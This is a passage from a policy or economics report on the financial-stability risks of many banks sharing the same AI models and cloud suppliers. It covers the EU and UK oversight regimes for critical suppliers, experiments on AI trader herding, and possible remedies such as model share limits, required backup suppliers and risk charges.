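Governments could instead reduce the cost of creating a model by paying for shared computing power. Suppose public funds covered $900 million of the $1 billion training cost. A developer with a tenth of the market in the earlier example would see its average cost fall from $11 to $2 per million tokens, the same as an unsubsidised monopolist's. Ten developers could then compete, at a public cost of $9 billion. But if they trained on similar data, deployers might pay less and still get the same wrong answers. More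 developers would also have models powerful enough to need strong safeguards, so a government would have reason to make the subsidy conditional on safety testing.

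## Oversight of suppliers that many banks share

The EU Data Act helps individual customers leave a supplier. Financial regulators also worry that hundreds of banks could lose the same supplier at once, or that similar models could cause them all to make the same bad loans. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, has monitored reliance on shared suppliers since 2017.

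### Two ways for banks to fail together

Suppose ten banks use a model that runs on one company's cloud to check card payments for fraud. If the cloud fails, all ten must either block payments or let them through unchecked, and a customer with accounts at two of the banks may be unable to pay from either.

Banks can also fail together even when all their systems are working. Suppose their models all underestimate the risk of lending to commercial landlords. The banks lend too much, property prices rise, and the loans look safe until prices fall. The banks then cut lending at the same time, which pushes prices down further. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misprice credit, and compared this to the collective misjudgment of risk before the 2008 crisis.

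In its June 2026 consultation paper, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warns about disruption at concentrated suppliers. It also warns that using the same models, data or infrastructure could lead institutions to behave alike and make a market panic worse.

Banks notice an outage within minutes, and the disruption usually ends when service returns. But a misjudgment shared by many banks can build up for years, and the losses remain after they replace the model. This can happen even if the banks use different suppliers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

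### What regulators can measure

The best public figures come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) summarises the results. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers received 44% of the mentions when firms named their providers, up from 18%. The top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of cloud usage.

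The 44% figure is only a rough measure of concentration, because it counts how often firms named a provider, not how much they used it. It also does not measure how many firms ran the same model. The stakes seemed modest at the time, as firms rated only 16% of the uses that outside suppliers had implemented, and 12% of those based on foundation models, as highly material to their business.

Regulators know much less about correlated decisions. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few respondents collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. The Board suggests counting how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model, which would measure monoculture much more closely than the providers' shares do.

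### The European regime

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for digital services and mark those that support critical or important functions. For those functions, it must also have a tested exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how it would move to them. Before signing a contract that supports such a function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The Act defines digital services broadly enough that access to a model through an API should count.

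The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's financial customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide.

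One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of $36.5 billion, the maximum fine would be $1 million a day.

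The overseer has less power over the changes themselves. A supplier can reject a recommendation if it explains why. National regulators can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service, although that would cause the kind of disruption the law is supposed to prevent.

The authorities published their first list in November 2025. It named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it.

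### The British regime

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties". The process usually starts with a recommendation from a financial regulator and takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The rules took effect in January 2025 but bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains.

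The powers applied to no supplier for more than a year. In April 2026, Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained that they were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The first four designations took effect on 13 July and cover subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*).

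The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee these suppliers jointly. They can gather information, assess how well a supplier would withstand disruption, and make and enforce rules for suppliers. Their powers cover only the services that matter to the financial system as a whole. Banks remain responsible for the risks of relying on a supplier. Since 2022, the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks to have a written exit plan for every material outsourcing contract, including a plan for leaving suddenly.

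### The missing model developers

Three of the four companies designated in Britain also develop AI models, but the Treasury designated them for their cloud services. It has not designated any company whose main business is developing models. The Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud companies, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). More designations may follow, since Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes a rolling programme.

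Checking the resilience of clouds doesn't address the risk that a model will be suspended. Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost access to Claude Fable 5 when it was suspended in June 2026, although their clouds were working normally. A bank that depended on Fable would have lost it for 19 days even if a regulator had found all three clouds resilient.

The regime exists for services whose failure could threaten financial stability, so there is a reasonable case for waiting to designate model suppliers while banks use models for tasks like drafting emails. But banks could start using models for critical work faster than the government can respond. In 2021, the Financial Policy Committee concluded that without more direct oversight, reliance on a few cloud and other critical suppliers could increase the risks to stability. The first designations came five years later, though the next ones should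 be quicker now that the law exists.

### What oversight leaves alone

Overseers can make a shared supplier fail less often and recover faster. They do much less to reduce correlated decisions, because a model that is always available can still produce the same errors about the same borrowers at every bank that uses it. Better reliability may even encourage more banks to choose the same model.

The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices also leave most of the work to individual institutions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version came out in October 2026 and that the practices are voluntary. The June draft advised each institution to monitor and manage its own concentration risk and to have a plan for switching to another AI supplier or doing the work by hand. This is sensible for one bank, but a bank cannot see its rivals' plans.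 If 30 banks name the same backup supplier, each plan may look sound on its own, but all 30 may fail together. A regulator that collected the plans could discover this, so it should compare them as well as check each one.

Oversight could also favour large suppliers. Suppose it costs $10 million a year to satisfy a regulator's requirements. That is 0.01% of revenue for a cloud business with sales of $100 billion, but 10% for a model developer with sales of $100 million. The small developer would probably not be designated, but banks would still ask it for audits, certificates and detailed disclosures. According to the Board's draft, a bank may decide against a model if it can't get enough assurance from the supplier or make up for the gap with its own controls. A supplier that regulators already inspect may then look like the safe choice. British rules are meant to limit this effect by forbidding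 designated suppliers from implying that regulators endorse them. But the EU lets suppliers volunteer for designation, which some might do for the reputation it brings.

### Whether AI traders herd

Traders herd when they copy other people's trades and ignore their own information. In the earlier example of firms choosing between two AI models, firms began copying after two matching choices. A market price makes herding less likely.

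Suppose a share will be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability. Each trader gets an independent hint that is right 70% of the time, and a dealer sets the price at the share's expected value, given the trades so far. After one purchase, the price is $70. A trader with a bad hint now values the share at $50 and sells, while a trader with a good hint values it at about $84 and buys. Each trader follows their own hint, so herding never starts.

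In the 2025 Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee ran this type of experiment with language models instead of people. The models relied more on their own information than human professionals had in the original experiment, and they herded less. But they did herd when the researchers changed the market to make herding profitable and told them to maximise profit.

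These results are reassuring about copying but not about shared models, because the experiment gave the traders separate hints. Traders who ask one model to interpret the same company report may all get the same hint. If five of them buy because of it, a dealer who believes their hints are independent will raise the price to almost $99. The chance that the share is worth $100 is still only 70%, so the price will collapse three times in ten. Nobody has herded, since each trader followed their own hint. A dealer who knew about the shared model would have stopped at $70, which is a good reason to publish how many institutions use each model.

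Experiments outside finance show that AI agents can crowd into the same choices without copying each other. In a simulated freight market, buyers that all ran on one model rushed to the same few trucking firms on the first day, and mixing models from three developers did not clearly reduce the crowding.

In 2025, the Financial Stability Board found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations had affected market outcomes. It cited a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors relied on ChatGPT for its outages to affect the market, but not that they were all trading in the same direction. Few regulators collect the relevant data, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to the size of the risk.

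### Measures aimed at sharing itself

Governments could directly address banks' reliance on the same suppliers. The measures below target different failures, so a regulator would first have to decide which failure concerned it most.

| Measure | Failure it targets | Accuracy given up | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one model's share of a sector | the same wrong decisions everywhere | some firms must use a weaker model | financial or competition regulator |
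| Required second supplier | outages and withdrawn models | none if the backup stands idle, some if it does live work | banking supervisor |
| Public purchasing from several suppliers | too few suppliers | some, in public bodies' own work | government purchasing departments |
| Charge for sharing a supplier or model | outages or wrong decisions, depending on the design | each firm decides whether accuracy is worth the charge | banking supervisor |

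Creel and Hellman proposed making it illegal for one company, or its algorithm, to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. Hedden and Raghavan quote the proposal but doubt that monoculture excludes more people. Their argument is weaker for lending because the number of loans can change.

Suppose the best credit model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants and the next best refuses 12%. If every lender uses the best model, 10% of creditworthy applicants who try two lenders will be refused by both. Limiting each model to half of the lenders raises the average error to 11%. If the models' errors were independent, the limit would cut double refusals to about 6%. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, double refusals fall only to 9%, a small gain for the lost accuracy.

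The limit would also be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to decide whether two banks that fine-tune the same open-weight model are using one algorithm or two. The EU's registers would help only partly, because they list contracts rather than the model behind each lending decision. If the best model reached its limit, someone would have to decide which banks could keep it. A rule that favoured existing customers would put new banks at a disadvantage.

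A regulator could require banks to keep a second model from another supplier ready for critical work and to test it regularly. An idle backup costs money but doesn't affect accuracy until the bank needs it. Sending it some live work is a better test, but lowers accuracy if the backup is the weaker model. If a bank gives 20% of its cases to a model that is two percentage points less accurate, its overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points, or 400 extra mistakes in 100,000 decisions.

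Requiring banks to have a backup supplier would add little variety between them if they all gave most of their work to the same model. The Financial Stability Board warns that too many suppliers can make a bank's systems complex and hard to manage, so a regulator should require a backup only where an outage would do serious harm.

A government can split its own AI purchases among several developers without imposing anything on private firms, though private banks could still all choose the market leader. If a tax office and a state-owned bank buy from different developers, an outage is less likely to stop both, and a smaller developer gets a dependable customer. The government could also give extra credit to bidders whose models correctly answer questions that the market leader's model gets wrong, since two models that make the same mistakes offer little protection against errors.

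**Risk charges.** A charge could make each bank pay for the risk that its choice adds to the system. In the earlier example of ten firms, each failed on 1% of days, and the harm was $100,000 times the square of the number of firms that failed together. Two firms with separate suppliers both fail on 0.01% of days. If they share a supplier, they both fail on 1% of days, which is 0.99 percentage points more often. Squaring the number of failures counts each pair twice, so the extra expected harm per pair is

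2 × 0.0099 × $100,000 = $1,980 a day

Each firm should therefore pay $1,980 a day for every other firm that shares its supplier. If all ten firms used one supplier, each would pay $17,820 a day. A firm that would lose $25,000 a day by moving to a less accurate model would stay and pay the charge, while one that would lose only $5,000 would leave. If four firms left for separate suppliers, the charge for each of the other six would fall to $9,900. A share limit, by contrast, could force out the firm that benefits most from the shared model.

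A charge for correlated decisions would have to depend on how similar the models' errors are. With the same rates and harm as in the example, the regulator would multiply the charge for each pair by the correlation between their errors. If that correlation were 0.6, a bank that switched from the shared model to another would save only 40% of its charge. If the charge were based on the supplier's name, the bank would save all of it, although most of the risk would remain.

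Banking supervisors already require the largest global banks to hold extra capital because their failure would harm others, so the principle is familiar. The fees that critical suppliers pay under the EU Act only cover the cost of oversight, so they do not serve this purpose. Measuring the correlation would be the hard part. A supervisor could run banks' models on the same past loan applications and compare their mistakes, much as the European Banking Authority already compares banks' conventional risk models. But the supervisor would know the outcome only for applicants who got a loan, so it could miss creditworthy people whom every model refuses.
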